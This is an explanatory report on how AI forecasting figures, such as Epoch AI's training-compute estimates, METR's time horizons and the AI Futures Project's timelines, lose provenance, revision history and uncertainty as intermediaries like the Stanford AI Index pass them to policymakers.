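# Intermediaries that relay AI forecasting data to policymakers

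## Who produces AI forecasting data and how it reaches government

AI forecasting data are figures on how fast artificial intelligence is advancing and where it may stand in a few years. Examples include how much computation goes into training a new system, how long a task an AI agent can finish, and when a company might automate the work of its own programmers. A few small research organisations produce most of the public figures. Officials and legislators seldom open those organisations' datasets, and usually see the figures in an annual report, think tank paper or briefing note that someone else wrote.

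The usual route starts with a source group, the organisation that makes the original estimate. An intermediary then repackages the estimate for readers in government. Intermediaries include the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), many think tanks, and Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly compilation of data on AI. A briefing writer in a ministry or a parliamentary research service takes the figure from the intermediary, and the policymaker reads the briefing.

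In the simplest case, a single intermediary stands between the data's producer and policymakers, as in one example from Germany. Philip Fox, a policy specialist at the KIRA Center, and his colleagues wrote a report on Germany's strategy for AI computing power, relying heavily on a database of large chip clusters that the research group Epoch AI maintains. Fox told Epoch AI (2026), for its review of the previous year, that the report then informed conversations with senior German policymakers.

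### The source groups

Source groups publish measured trends, estimates of quantities that companies don't disclose, and forecasts. Many well-known numbers mix these types, which is one reason they are easy to misread.

Epoch AI began in 2021 as a group of volunteers collecting data on machine learning models, according to its *Making sense of AI*, and had 21 full-time staff by 2025. It tests new models, tracks data centres through satellite images and building permits, and extrapolates trends towards 2030. Its best-known series covers training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which researchers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). Epoch AI estimates on its summary page that training compute for frontier language models, the most advanced of their day, has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. It lists Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, as the largest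 known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Developers often do not disclose training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. Suppose a hypothetical model was trained on 10,000 chips for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), each chip could perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and 40% of that capacity went into useful work. Multiplying these four numbers gives about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The chip's speed is on the manufacturer's data sheet, but the other three numbers may all be guesses.

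A careful estimator therefore attaches an uncertainty interval, a range that should contain the true value with a stated probability. For Osprey, a 90% interval might run from 2 × 10²⁵ to 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI's fivefold growth rate has a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold, and its staff also grade their confidence in individual database entries. Two 90% intervals can reflect different kinds of uncertainty. For its opinion polls, Epoch AI (2025) computes a 90% interval as p ± 1.645 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share giving an answer and n is the number of respondents. If 40% of 1,000 people say yes, the interval is about 37.5% to 42.5%. This formula accounts only for chance in who happened to answer, whereas Osprey's interval would depend largely on the estimator's judgement about unseen inputs.

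The database keeps changing. Epoch AI's summary page lists more than 3,200 models, while the 24 November 2026 entry on its *AI scaling* page lists more than 3,700. Each download is therefore a snapshot of the database on one date. Without that date, a later reader cannot tell whether a difference between two charts reflects a real disagreement or only data downloaded on different dates.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that measures what the most advanced AI agents can do and studies whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Its most quoted measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity,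 and times them. It then runs each AI agent six times on every task, fits a curve that predicts success from the human time, and finds the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50%. For OpenAI's GPT-5, that length was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Success varied widely between tasks of similar length. Among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

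Time horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after METR introduced the measure in March 2025, and METR has struggled to keep its tasks hard enough to measure them. In May 2026 it warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its current task set. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's newest capability update, also states in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

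The AI Futures Project publishes forecasts that give dates and probabilities for future events. Its *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander et al., 2025) describes a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years. Many readers took the title as the group's central prediction. In November 2025 the group added a note explaining that 2027 had been its single most likely year, but that its forecasters' medians, the dates by which each saw a 50% chance of superhuman AI, were somewhat later. The median falls after the most likely year when a forecast has a long tail of late dates.

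Those dates change often. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an AI that a company would choose to keep over all its human software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all thought that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive during 2027 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has made its forecasts conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it.

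Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus post a question with a rule for settling it, collect probabilities from whoever takes part, and publish a combined forecast that changes as participants revise their predictions. The AI Futures Project has run a similar public survey, asking people to predict 2026 benchmark scores and company revenues.

These groups also use one another's work. According to *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, a critical post on a rationalist forum, METR's time horizons were the main input to the *AI 2027* forecast, which had an audience of millions that included the US Vice President. The November 2026 forecasts relied more on a METR report than on any other source. An official who treats agreement between METR's numbers and the AI Futures Project's dates as independent confirmation is counting some of the same evidence twice.

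### Why officials rely on intermediaries

The most obvious reason policymakers rely on intermediaries is lack of time. A legislator who has one afternoon for AI will not spend it studying a spreadsheet of 3,700 models or fitting a logistic curve. Some legislators also have little experience using AI. *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it* (Otterbein, Solender and Kight, 2026) cites critics who think politicians cannot grasp the pace of change without trying the tools. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, argued in *What is Epoch?* (Epoch AI, 2025) that most information about AI stays by default with a few people close to the technology, and that policymakers get a limited and delayed view.

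Governments could gather more of the data themselves. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023) proposed monitoring AI much as governments monitor other sectors. The UK now has an AI Economics Institute, whose job includes getting evidence to policymakers "in the right form, at the right time", according to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute*. But the institute studies jobs, productivity and growth, so departments still have to get data on training compute or time horizons from outside government.

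It then matters which organization a chart is credited to. The AI Futures Project calls for a pause or a substantial slowing of frontier development, so a civil servant who cites it seems to take a side. Citing Stanford does not give that impression, and AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) presents the Index as an independent source that policymakers and government agencies already use. Epoch AI tries to earn the same standing by not lobbying or making policy recommendations. Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI told Epoch AI that in Washington it is "highly trusted by all camps", though Epoch AI chose that testimonial for a document that also asks for donations.

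A figure published under a neutral organization's name can still raise questions about that organization's ties to AI companies. OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, and Epoch AI at first disclosed the funding only to contributors who asked, which Sevilla later called a mistake. Epoch AI now lists its large donors and clients on its *Funders* page, where it also discloses that it holds some semiconductor and AI stocks. METR takes no money from AI companies but accepts free use of their models. A reader of a briefing that credits only the intermediary has no reason to look up these ties.

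Source groups want intermediaries to use their work. Epoch AI advertises on its site that the Stanford AI Index and the UK government cite it, and it counted 107 notable mentions in media and reports during 2025, twice as many as the year before. Intermediaries and governments are sometimes customers too. Epoch AI's clients have included the AI Index, the UK's science and technology department and the EU AI Office, and METR has a technical assistance contract with the EU office. Source groups also sometimes brief policymakers directly. In 2025 Epoch AI briefed US congressional staff, the British government's AI directorate and, at an Aspen Institute conference, members of Congress.

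### What can happen to a figure on the way

A figure starts out with three kinds of information attached. The first is its provenance, meaning who produced it, how, when and from what inputs. The second is its revision history, meaning how and why it changed after publication. METR makes its revision history public. In an entry for 3 March 2026, METR reported correcting a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements, and anyone using a February number needs to know that. The third is uncertainty, meaning the interval and any caveats in words.

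An intermediary can copy the figure, select it from among others, recalculate it or reword it. A figure for Osprey, the invented model, can go through all four.

Suppose a think tank copies "3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP" into a paper in March, with no date or link. In June the source group learns that the developer used 6,000 chips, not 10,000, and lowers its estimate to 2.1 × 10²⁵. The think tank copied the number correctly, but its paper still has the old estimate, and readers have no way to learn of the correction from it. A copied figure can, however, keep its source and caveats. The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* repeats an International Monetary Fund estimate that about 70% of British workers are in occupations with tasks AI could perform or enhance, cites the source in a footnote, and warns that such indices are indicative rather than precise.

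Selection is harder to spot because readers can't see what was left out. For example, an annual report charts the ten largest training runs and places Osprey tenth. Osprey would drop off the chart if its size were at the bottom of its estimated interval and might come fifth if it were at the top, but readers see a settled ranking.

Recalculating a published estimate produces a new figure. For example, a policy analyst might assume that 10¹⁸ operations cost one dollar and announce that Osprey cost $35 million to train. The source group never made that price assumption, yet its name may end up beside the result. Even if the price were exact, Osprey's interval would put the cost between $20 million and $60 million. Converting annual growth into a doubling time is safer. Fivefold growth a year means doubling every 5.2 months, and Epoch AI's interval of fourfold to sixfold becomes 6.0 to 4.6 months.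 The range is easy to convert too, but the person doing the conversion may leave it out.

Reanalysing published results sometimes adds knowledge. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. Difficulty hardly rose between human times of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested how uncertainty in the human times affects METR's results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a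 factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Rewording can change what a number is said to measure, even when the number stays the same. If Osprey took five times the training compute of its predecessor, a speechwriter may call it "five times as powerful", which is a claim about ability that nobody tested. METR's time horizon is also misdescribed. In METR (2026), one of the original paper's main authors complained that people overstate the measure's precision, and explained that it describes the difficulty of the task, not how long an AI can work independently. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Fox rewords the measure well in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, telling policymakers not to take any single horizon too literally and to watch the slope of the curve. ErnestScribbler's result supports that advice, though Fithian's is a reason not to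 read equal steps on the chart as equal gains in ability.

A single figure can go through several of these operations within days. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues repeated all of this and then attributed a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI. Their figure is consistent with taking 80% of the doubling on a logarithmic scale (2 to the power 0.8 is 1.74), whereas taking 80% of the extra speed would give 1.8.

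Ten days later, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a digest of an MIT Technology Review article, described the finding as AI perhaps accelerating progress at Anthropic "by a factor of two". The digest left out METR's range of "1.3 to 3 times" and credited AI with the whole speed-up, whereas METR had attributed about four fifths of it to AI. METR attached no probability to the range, so an intermediary who printed it as a 90% interval would imply a precision that METR never claimed.

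## What the original datasets record about their own reliability

Readers can't tell what an intermediary has dropped from a figure unless they know what the source group published with it. Epoch AI, METR and the AI Futures Project all give some account of how reliable their numbers are and how those numbers have changed, but the accounts differ a good deal. For example, an outsider can compare METR's old results with its new ones, but can't do this for most of Epoch AI's results.

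### How Epoch AI estimates training compute

If a developer reports how much compute it used, Epoch AI enters that figure. Epoch AI's documentation page *Estimation* describes three ways to estimate the figure when the developer doesn't report it.

The simplest is the multiplication in the Osprey example, where the 40% was the utilisation, the share of the chips' top speed that training actually achieves. Epoch AI works through the case of ImageGPT, an OpenAI image model from 2020. OpenAI had written that the largest version took roughly 2,500 V100-days, a V100-day being one day's work by one Nvidia V100 chip. The chip can perform 125 × 10¹² operations a second, a day has 86,400 seconds, and Epoch AI assumes a utilisation of 0.3:

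2,500 × 125 × 10¹² × 0.3 × 86,400 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

OpenAI supplied only the figure of 2,500. Utilisation in large training runs is typically 30–50%, and 50% would have given 1.35 × 10²² FLOP. The chip's top speed depends on the number format, so Epoch AI also had to assume that OpenAI used 16-bit numbers, as a large company probably would have in 2020.

Epoch AI prefers to count operations directly when it knows enough about a model's architecture and training data, since counting requires no guess about utilisation. Running a neural network forwards takes about two operations per connection, a multiplication and an addition. Training also runs the network backwards to work out how to adjust it, which costs about twice as much as the forward run. That makes six operations per connection for each training example. For the usual kind of language model, the rule becomes:

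training compute = 6 × parameters × training examples × passes through the data

Estimates of training compute depend on the counting method, even for a fully documented model. Epoch AI's worked example is the model from *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. Adding up the layers gives 3.1 × 10⁸ operations to run one token (a word or part of a word) forwards through the model. Multiplying by three for the full training step, by 25,000 tokens per batch and by 300,000 batches gives about 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The shorter rule, applied to the paper's 213 million parameters, gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, over a third more. Most of the difference comes from about 62 million parameters in word tables, which the model looks up rather than multiplies.

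When a developer discloses neither its hardware nor its architecture, Epoch AI can estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose training compute it knows, and reads off the compute that would normally produce the model's score. A developer with better algorithms needs less compute for the same score, so a curve fitted to less efficient models would overestimate its compute. So when Epoch AI estimated the compute of leading language models from 2024, it used only comparison models that were about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family or more efficient.

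Epoch AI made these compute estimates by assuming that more compute brings higher scores, so they can't be used as evidence for that relationship. It tells users to exclude them from such analyses and records the estimation method in a separate column so that users can identify them. If an intermediary copies only the model names and FLOP figures, its readers can't tell which estimates to exclude.

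### What the confidence grades mean

Epoch AI grades its entries Confident, Likely or Speculative. Each grade stands for a 90% interval, given as a factor above and below the recorded value.

| Grade | 90% interval | Interval around 10²⁵ FLOP | Typical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | within 3× | 3.3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁵ | The developer reports the value, or Epoch AI has to assume only the utilisation |
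| Likely | within 10× | 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ | The developer leaves out a detail, such as the number format, that could change the answer fourfold |
| Speculative | within 31× | 3.2 × 10²³ to 3.1 × 10²⁶ | Epoch AI has only plausible ranges for the hardware and training time |

The documentation's example of a Speculative entry is OpenAI's GPT-4, whose hardware and training time Epoch AI inferred from secondhand reports. Epoch AI counts GPT-4 as the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which the European Union's AI Act imposes additional requirements. An interval of 31× in either direction around an estimate at that level runs from well below the legal threshold to well above it, and its upper bound is nearly a thousand times its lower bound.

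Charts of training compute normally use a logarithmic scale, on which each gridline marks a tenfold increase. On a chart running from 10²⁰ to 10²⁷ FLOP, the error bar for a Speculative model would span about three sevenths of the height. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows fivefold a year, and at that rate the trend line would take more than four years to rise from the bottom of the error bar to the top.

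Epoch AI's charts mark imprecise values with a small question mark instead of an error bar. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* explains the mark as a warning not to treat the value as very precise. Anyone who downloads the data and redraws the chart has to add the warning again.

Intermediaries can also overstate the uncertainty. The grade covers a model's training compute, parameter count and dataset size together, and reflects whichever is least certain. An entry can be Speculative because nobody knows the parameter count, even though the compute is well documented. A careful intermediary would check the entry's notes before drawing a 31× error bar around its compute.

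Growth rates are much more certain than individual data points because independent errors in many entries largely cancel out, though an error that many entries share would not. For example, if utilisation had risen over the years and Epoch AI had missed it, the estimated growth rate would be too low.

The grades have changed meaning. Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, last edited in February 2024, defined them only in words. It said a Speculative estimate used "multiple assumptions which could be wrong". Epoch AI added the 90% intervals in June 2024. An analyst who adds 31× error bars to data downloaded before then applies a definition Epoch AI had not yet adopted.

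### What Epoch AI keeps of its old values

Epoch AI's *Changelog* records the change in the grades. Its three entries, from June 2024 to July 2025, cover the documentation and how the site presents the data. In May 2025, for instance, Epoch AI changed its formula for the power used in training. No entry gives both an old and a new estimate for a particular model.

The 2024 guide describes a last-modified date on every row, which the database software updates automatically. The date shows that the row was edited, but not which value changed or what it was before. The edit may not have changed an estimate, since a monthly script also refreshes the citation counts. Notes on each entry explain the calculation behind the current value, which is good evidence of where it came from but doesn't reliably show how it has changed.

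When Epoch AI wrote the guide, a script saved the main table to the organisation's own Google Drive on the first day of each month. As of September 2025, the public data page offered only the current files, and neither the guide nor the changelog mentions a public archive of earlier ones. Someone who wants to know what Epoch AI estimated for a model two years ago therefore needs a copy saved by a web archive or another researcher, which may not exist.

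Epoch AI's download instructions make it easy to lose track of which version of the data a chart uses. They include a few lines of code that fetch the current file, so the same program can draw different charts in March and September. The ready-made citation is dated July 2025, although Epoch AI updated the files on 18 September. Only the access date, which the user must fill in, shows which version the user had. An intermediary that wants others to be able to check its chart should also save the file.

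### How METR computes a time horizon and its interval

METR publishes more of what an outsider needs to check its work. METR (2026) gives the curve that it fits to each AI model's results:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time a task takes a human, and h and β are numbers METR estimates for each model. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope, β, describes how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. It also determines the 80% horizon, which equals h × (1/4)^(1/β).

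The time horizon depends heavily on the chosen success rate. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours in March 2026. With a slope of 0.6, which roughly fits METR's results for that model, the 80% horizon is about 1 hour 11 minutes. A briefing that gives "METR's time horizon" without the success rate could be referring to either figure.

METR gets its intervals by bootstrapping, a way to estimate how much a result depends on the particular data collected. It groups its roughly 230 tasks into about 80 families of similar tasks. It then draws families at random, so that some come up more than once and others not at all, and does the same with the tasks in each family and the attempts at each task. It fits the curve again after each draw, and the spread of the results gives the interval.

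For Claude Opus 4.5, METR reported a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that interval is more than four times the central estimate. METR reports 95% intervals, whereas Epoch AI's grades represent 90% intervals, so a chart that shows both should label each with its confidence level.

Bootstrapping accounts for the choice of tasks, which METR considers the largest source of uncertainty, but it treats the human times as exact, even though METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. Correcting for this noise might lower Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 25–40%, though METR warns against relying on those numbers. In the other direction, ErnestScribbler found that taking failed human attempts into account raised horizons by 28–47%. Adding the uncertainty in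 the human times widened the intervals by only 14%, so the bigger worry is that the times are all wrong in the same direction.

The shape of the fitted curve can also cause better results to produce a lower score. When METR altered Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. In the original results, a few failures on very easy tasks had flattened the curve, so it fell to 50% at a longer task length.

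METR found that reasonable alternatives of this kind usually produced results within its published intervals. Intermediaries therefore have good reason to print the interval, even though its calculation doesn't account for some errors.

### What changed in version 1.1 and afterwards

On 29 January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), most of the original tasks took people 8 hours or less and were becoming too easy for the best AI agents. METR added longer tasks and removed some flawed ones. With the new set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's estimated time horizon rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes, a small change compared with the estimate's uncertainty interval.

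The trend since 2023 changed more. Its doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, which raises annual growth from about 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold. A reader who didn't know about the new version might think AI progress had suddenly accelerated, when part of the change came from measuring the same models with different tasks.

METR's best-known doubling time is a third figure, about seven months, which it estimated in March 2025 using models released since 2019. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about version 1.1, converts this to 3.3-fold annual growth and, in its full title, puts the new rate at "10x/Year". But comparing the seven months with a rate for recent years mixes the change in tasks with the change in period. The fair comparison for version 1.1 is between 165 days and 131 days.

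METR's estimates changed again with its correction of 3 March 2026. Its software had included a penalty that made the fitted curves too shallow. Removing it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and generally raised the 80% horizons.

A patient reader can trace these changes. METR displays versions 1.0 and 1.1 on the same page, with a dated list of updates and links to its analysis code and data. The list includes the March correction but not its size, though a separate METR note gives the details. Outsiders can recompute the horizons from the recorded results, but they can't repeat most of the tests because METR keeps about 85% of the tasks private to stop developers from training models on them.

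Fithian recommended in October 2026 that people read time horizons alongside plots of how well the underlying model fits. The update that Kinniment and colleagues published the following month includes an appendix of diagnostics and a section of robustness checks. Such detail is easily lost in news coverage. In a story about the update, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) took the newest doubling time, 3.6 months, from another outlet, The Information, and wrote that the original chart had shown a doubling roughly every four months. METR's original estimate was seven months, and four months is much closer to the estimate in version 1.1.

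### How the AI Futures Project publishes its revisions

A forecast of an event that hasn't happened can't be checked against a measurement. But a forecaster can publish the old forecast, the new one and the reasons for the change, and the AI Futures Project aims to do this every quarter.

In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's group gave four reasons for moving its forecast dates earlier. It had switched to METR's version 1.1, added newly tested models and shortened its estimate of the current doubling time, and Kokotajlo had lowered the 80% time horizon that he thought an AI would need to replace a company's software engineers from three years to one. His colleague Eli Lifland's median date for such an AI moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. The group also gave the new METR version as a reason for the shorter doubling time, so that change counted twice. Kokotajlo (2026) linked to saved copies of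 each forecaster's January and April forecasts, so readers can look up the old probabilities as well as the old medians.

By August the group had changed its method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explained that nobody knows what time horizon would be long enough to replace human programmers, or whether any would. They gave most weight instead to how much AI speeds up programmers' work. Kokotajlo's median guesses were that AI doubled programmers' speed, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that replacing programmers would require a 20-fold speed-up. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and leads to May 2028.

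The resulting dates were only slightly earlier than before, but the group was now forecasting what would happen if nothing deliberately slowed AI development. Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that they had not been clear about this before, and that some of them had already been making the assumption. They also edited their older supplementary materials to match. A chart that joins the April and August medians with a line needs a note about the change in assumption.

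In the November update, Lifland and colleagues acknowledged an error. They inferred from METR's estimates that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, but even their fastest model-based forecast from August had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. They listed possible explanations without settling on one. Their new methods put the arrival of an AI that could replace human researchers anywhere from February 2027 to mid-2028, and an intermediary that writes only "2027" omits that range.

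The group also grades its old predictions. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) judged in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their *AI 2027* scenario. They later added a note to the post saying that data up to July suggested 75%. The February analysis also included a 75% figure, the average over individual predictions, which they considered a worse guide than the average over categories. A briefing that cites the post for "75%" needs to give the date and the method so that readers can tell the two figures apart.

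## How the Stanford AI Index turns outside data into an annual report

The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) compiles the AI Index mostly from data that other organisations collected. The ninth edition, *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), runs to more than 400 pages. Few officials will read all of it, so HAI also provides ten highlights at the front of the chapter on research and development, fifteen takeaways at the front of the whole report, and a summary article on its website. HAI can therefore edit a figure from Epoch AI several times before a journalist sees it.

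### Who runs the Index and who supplies the data

Raymond Perrault of SRI International, a research institute, and Yolanda Gil of the University of Southern California lead an 18-member steering committee. Most members are academics, but Jack Clark works for Anthropic, James Manyika for Google, Juan Carlos Niebles for Salesforce and Yoav Shoham for AI21 Labs, all of which build AI systems. Stanford HAI prints these affiliations near the front of the report and lists the Index's supporting partners on a separate page. In the introduction, it contrasts the Index with data producers that have "a stake in the technology's success". Some committee members have such a stake too. That doesn't mean they influenced any particular number, but an official who cites the Index for its neutrality should know about it.

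Seven organisations supplied data for the 2026 edition, including GitHub, LinkedIn and McKinsey. Epoch AI supplied the data on training compute and AI chips. HAI thanks Jean-Stanislas Denain, an Epoch AI researcher, for the data and also lists him as a contributor to the research chapter, so at least one contributor knew the database well.

The appendix gives the most detail on work that the Index team did itself, such as classifying publications and patents. Training compute estimates are instead explained in a chapter footnote that summarises Epoch AI's three estimation methods and links to its documentation, but doesn't mention Epoch AI's confidence grades.

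The Index assumes that the benchmark scores companies report are "accurate and factual", according to its appendix. But Perrault and Gil write in their opening message that independent testing does not always confirm what developers report. A briefing that cites a benchmark score from the Index may therefore be repeating the developer's own claim.

### From the database to the chart

Index staff took their snapshot of Epoch AI's model database on 12 February 2026, two months before the report came out. If training compute at the frontier grows fivefold a year, it increases by about 30% in two months. A footnote in Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), the chapter that uses most of this data, gives the snapshot date and explains that counts for past years may differ from those in the previous edition.

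The staff then redraw the data in the Index's style. A line under each chart based on Epoch AI's data names "Epoch AI, 2026" as the source and the Index as the maker of the chart. This label is probably the most durable sourcing information in the report. HAI offers high-resolution images of every chart for download, and an image pasted into a slide still shows the source's name, but not the date of the snapshot, which is in the footnote.

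The chapter also warns that Epoch AI chooses notable models by hand, so the list is "not a census of all AI models". HAI advises readers to treat trends as patterns within that list. Many users of the data omit this warning.

The chart comparing American and Chinese training compute plots selected models from 2018 to 2025, with labels for models including Grok 4 and GPT-4 from the United States and DeepSeek-V3 from China. None of the points has an error bar, although Epoch AI's 90% interval for a Speculative entry such as GPT-4 runs from 1/31 of the estimate to 31 times the estimate. In the text beside the chart, HAI acknowledges that the comparison "cannot be fully substantiated" for recent years because American developers have not reported their training compute. Anyone who downloads only the image will not see this caveat.

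A careful intermediary can't easily fix the chart either, because HAI's licence lets others copy the report but not publish altered versions. A ministry that wants error bars would have to draw its own chart from Epoch AI's data, whose licence permits changes.

### From the chapter to the takeaways

Epoch AI's estimate of the world's AI computing capacity loses its caveats within a single chapter. Because AI chips vary in speed, Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. Companies don't publish complete sales figures for each chip, so Epoch AI estimates them from earnings reports, company disclosures, analyst coverage and media reports, according to its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

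In the body of the research chapter, Stanford HAI describes the growth in AI computing capacity as estimated and gives the total as "approximately 17.1 million H100-equivalents". A footnote explains that the data come from revenue, financial disclosures and analyst reports, and show broad trends rather than exact counts. It adds that the figures start in 2022 for Nvidia and Google but only in 2024 for other makers. In the highlight at the front of the chapter, Stanford HAI writes that capacity "grew 3.3x per year since 2022, reaching 17.1 million H100-equivalents". The highlight omits the words "estimated" and "approximately", the footnote and Epoch AI's name.

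The total is probably too low. In the chart, cumulative capacity rose by 3.9 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2025 but by only 0.5 million in the fourth. Chip sales are unlikely to have fallen that sharply, so the fourth-quarter data were probably incomplete. If the fourth quarter had matched the third, the total would have been 20.4 million.

HAI also omits the uncertainty interval for the growth rate. Its 400-page report prints only the central value of 3.3, in both the chapter and the highlight. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a web digest that summarizes Epoch AI's finding in a few bullet points, includes the 90% interval of 2.7-fold to 4.1-fold.

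Readers also cannot reproduce the 3.3 from the totals in HAI's chart, which rise about 3.9-fold a year, from 0.28 million at the end of 2022 to 17.07 million at the end of 2025. The rates differ because HAI's chart adds up all sales since the start of 2022, whereas Epoch AI fitted a trend to the capacity sold in each quarter, as Emberson explains in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*. Epoch AI has since found that quarterly sales of capacity grew roughly sixfold in 2023 but only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The 3.3 therefore averages the 2023 surge with the slower growth that followed, and was already a poor guide to the current pace when HAI published it.

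The name of a category can also change between a chapter and the report's takeaways. Industry produced 87 (91.6%) of the 95 notable models that Epoch AI listed for 2025. The chapter highlight correctly refers to over 90% of notable models, but the first takeaway refers to over 90% of "notable frontier models", and the second credits the United States with more "top-tier" models than China. Epoch AI also lists models for their historical importance or citations, so a notable model need not be near the frontier. A minister who reads only the takeaways will come away thinking that industry makes over 90% of the most advanced models, which may well be true but isn't what Epoch AI counted.

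Recalculation causes a different problem in the same takeaway, where Anthropic's best model leads China's best by "just 2.7%". The figure appears to come from Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), the report's home page, gives the top scores as 1,503 and 1,464, a difference of 39 points, or 2.7% of the lower score. But Arena's scale, like the rating scale in chess, has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every score would shrink the lead to 1.6% without changing the ranking or any of the predicted votes. A policymaker would learn more from the share of votes this lead predicts, which on the usual version of the scale is about 56% for the leading model.

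Some changes are simple errors. According to the research chapter published in April, running OpenAI's GPT-4o for a year may use more water than 12 million people need for drinking. The figure is 1.2 million in the takeaways of a later copy of the full report and in HAI's own summary article, *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026). The larger number still appears in press coverage such as AlgeriaTech's *The Stanford Number That Reframes the AI Debate*. Lynch's article also gives generative AI adoption in the United Arab Emirates as 54%, while the report has 64%. The home page's text description of a map of data centres, which people with screen readers rely on, ranks China second to the United States, but Germany and the United Kingdom both have more data centres than China in the report's data.

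### The carbon emissions of Grok 4

Besides reprinting other people's estimates, the Index team calculates the carbon dioxide emissions from training well-known models. Its estimate for xAI's Grok 4, 72,816 tons of CO₂ equivalent, became one of the most repeated numbers in the 2026 edition. Epoch AI's estimate for the same model is about twice as high.

According to the appendix, the team estimated carbon emissions with a public calculator, which it checked against published emission values. The calculator multiplies the chips' running hours by their power use and by the carbon emitted per kilowatt-hour. The hours came from Epoch AI's database or from the developers' papers. For newer chips such as the H100, the team substituted the older Nvidia A100. It chose the electricity region by where the model's developers were located, which may not be where the data centre is.

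The appendix doesn't list the inputs for each model, but those for Grok 4 can be inferred. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 246 million H100-hours, and an A100 has a rated power of 0.4 kilowatts. Multiplying these by 0.74 kg of CO₂ per kilowatt-hour gives exactly 72,816 tons. The 0.74 is a guess chosen to fit, but changing it by 0.01 changes the result by 984 tons, so a carbon value with two decimals would match to the nearest ton by chance only about once in a thousand times.

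| Step | Stanford HAI (inferred) | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 246 million | 246 million |
| Power per chip | 0.4 kW | 0.7 kW |
| Other computing hardware | not included | × 2.03 |
| Cooling and power conversion | not included | × 1.2 |
| Average power as a share of the maximum | not included | × 0.75 |
| Electricity | 98 GWh | 315 GWh |
| CO₂ equivalent per kWh | 0.74 kg | 0.49 kg |
| Emissions | 72,816 tons | 154,000 tons |

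If this reconstruction is right, the Index's electricity figure is less than a third of Epoch AI's, mainly because it uses the wrong chip and leaves out networking and cooling. The Index's higher carbon value offsets part of the shortfall. Epoch AI used the emissions of natural gas because xAI trained Grok 4 at a Memphis site that relied on gas turbines. Correcting only the power rating, to that of the H100, would have raised the Index's result to about 127,000 tons.

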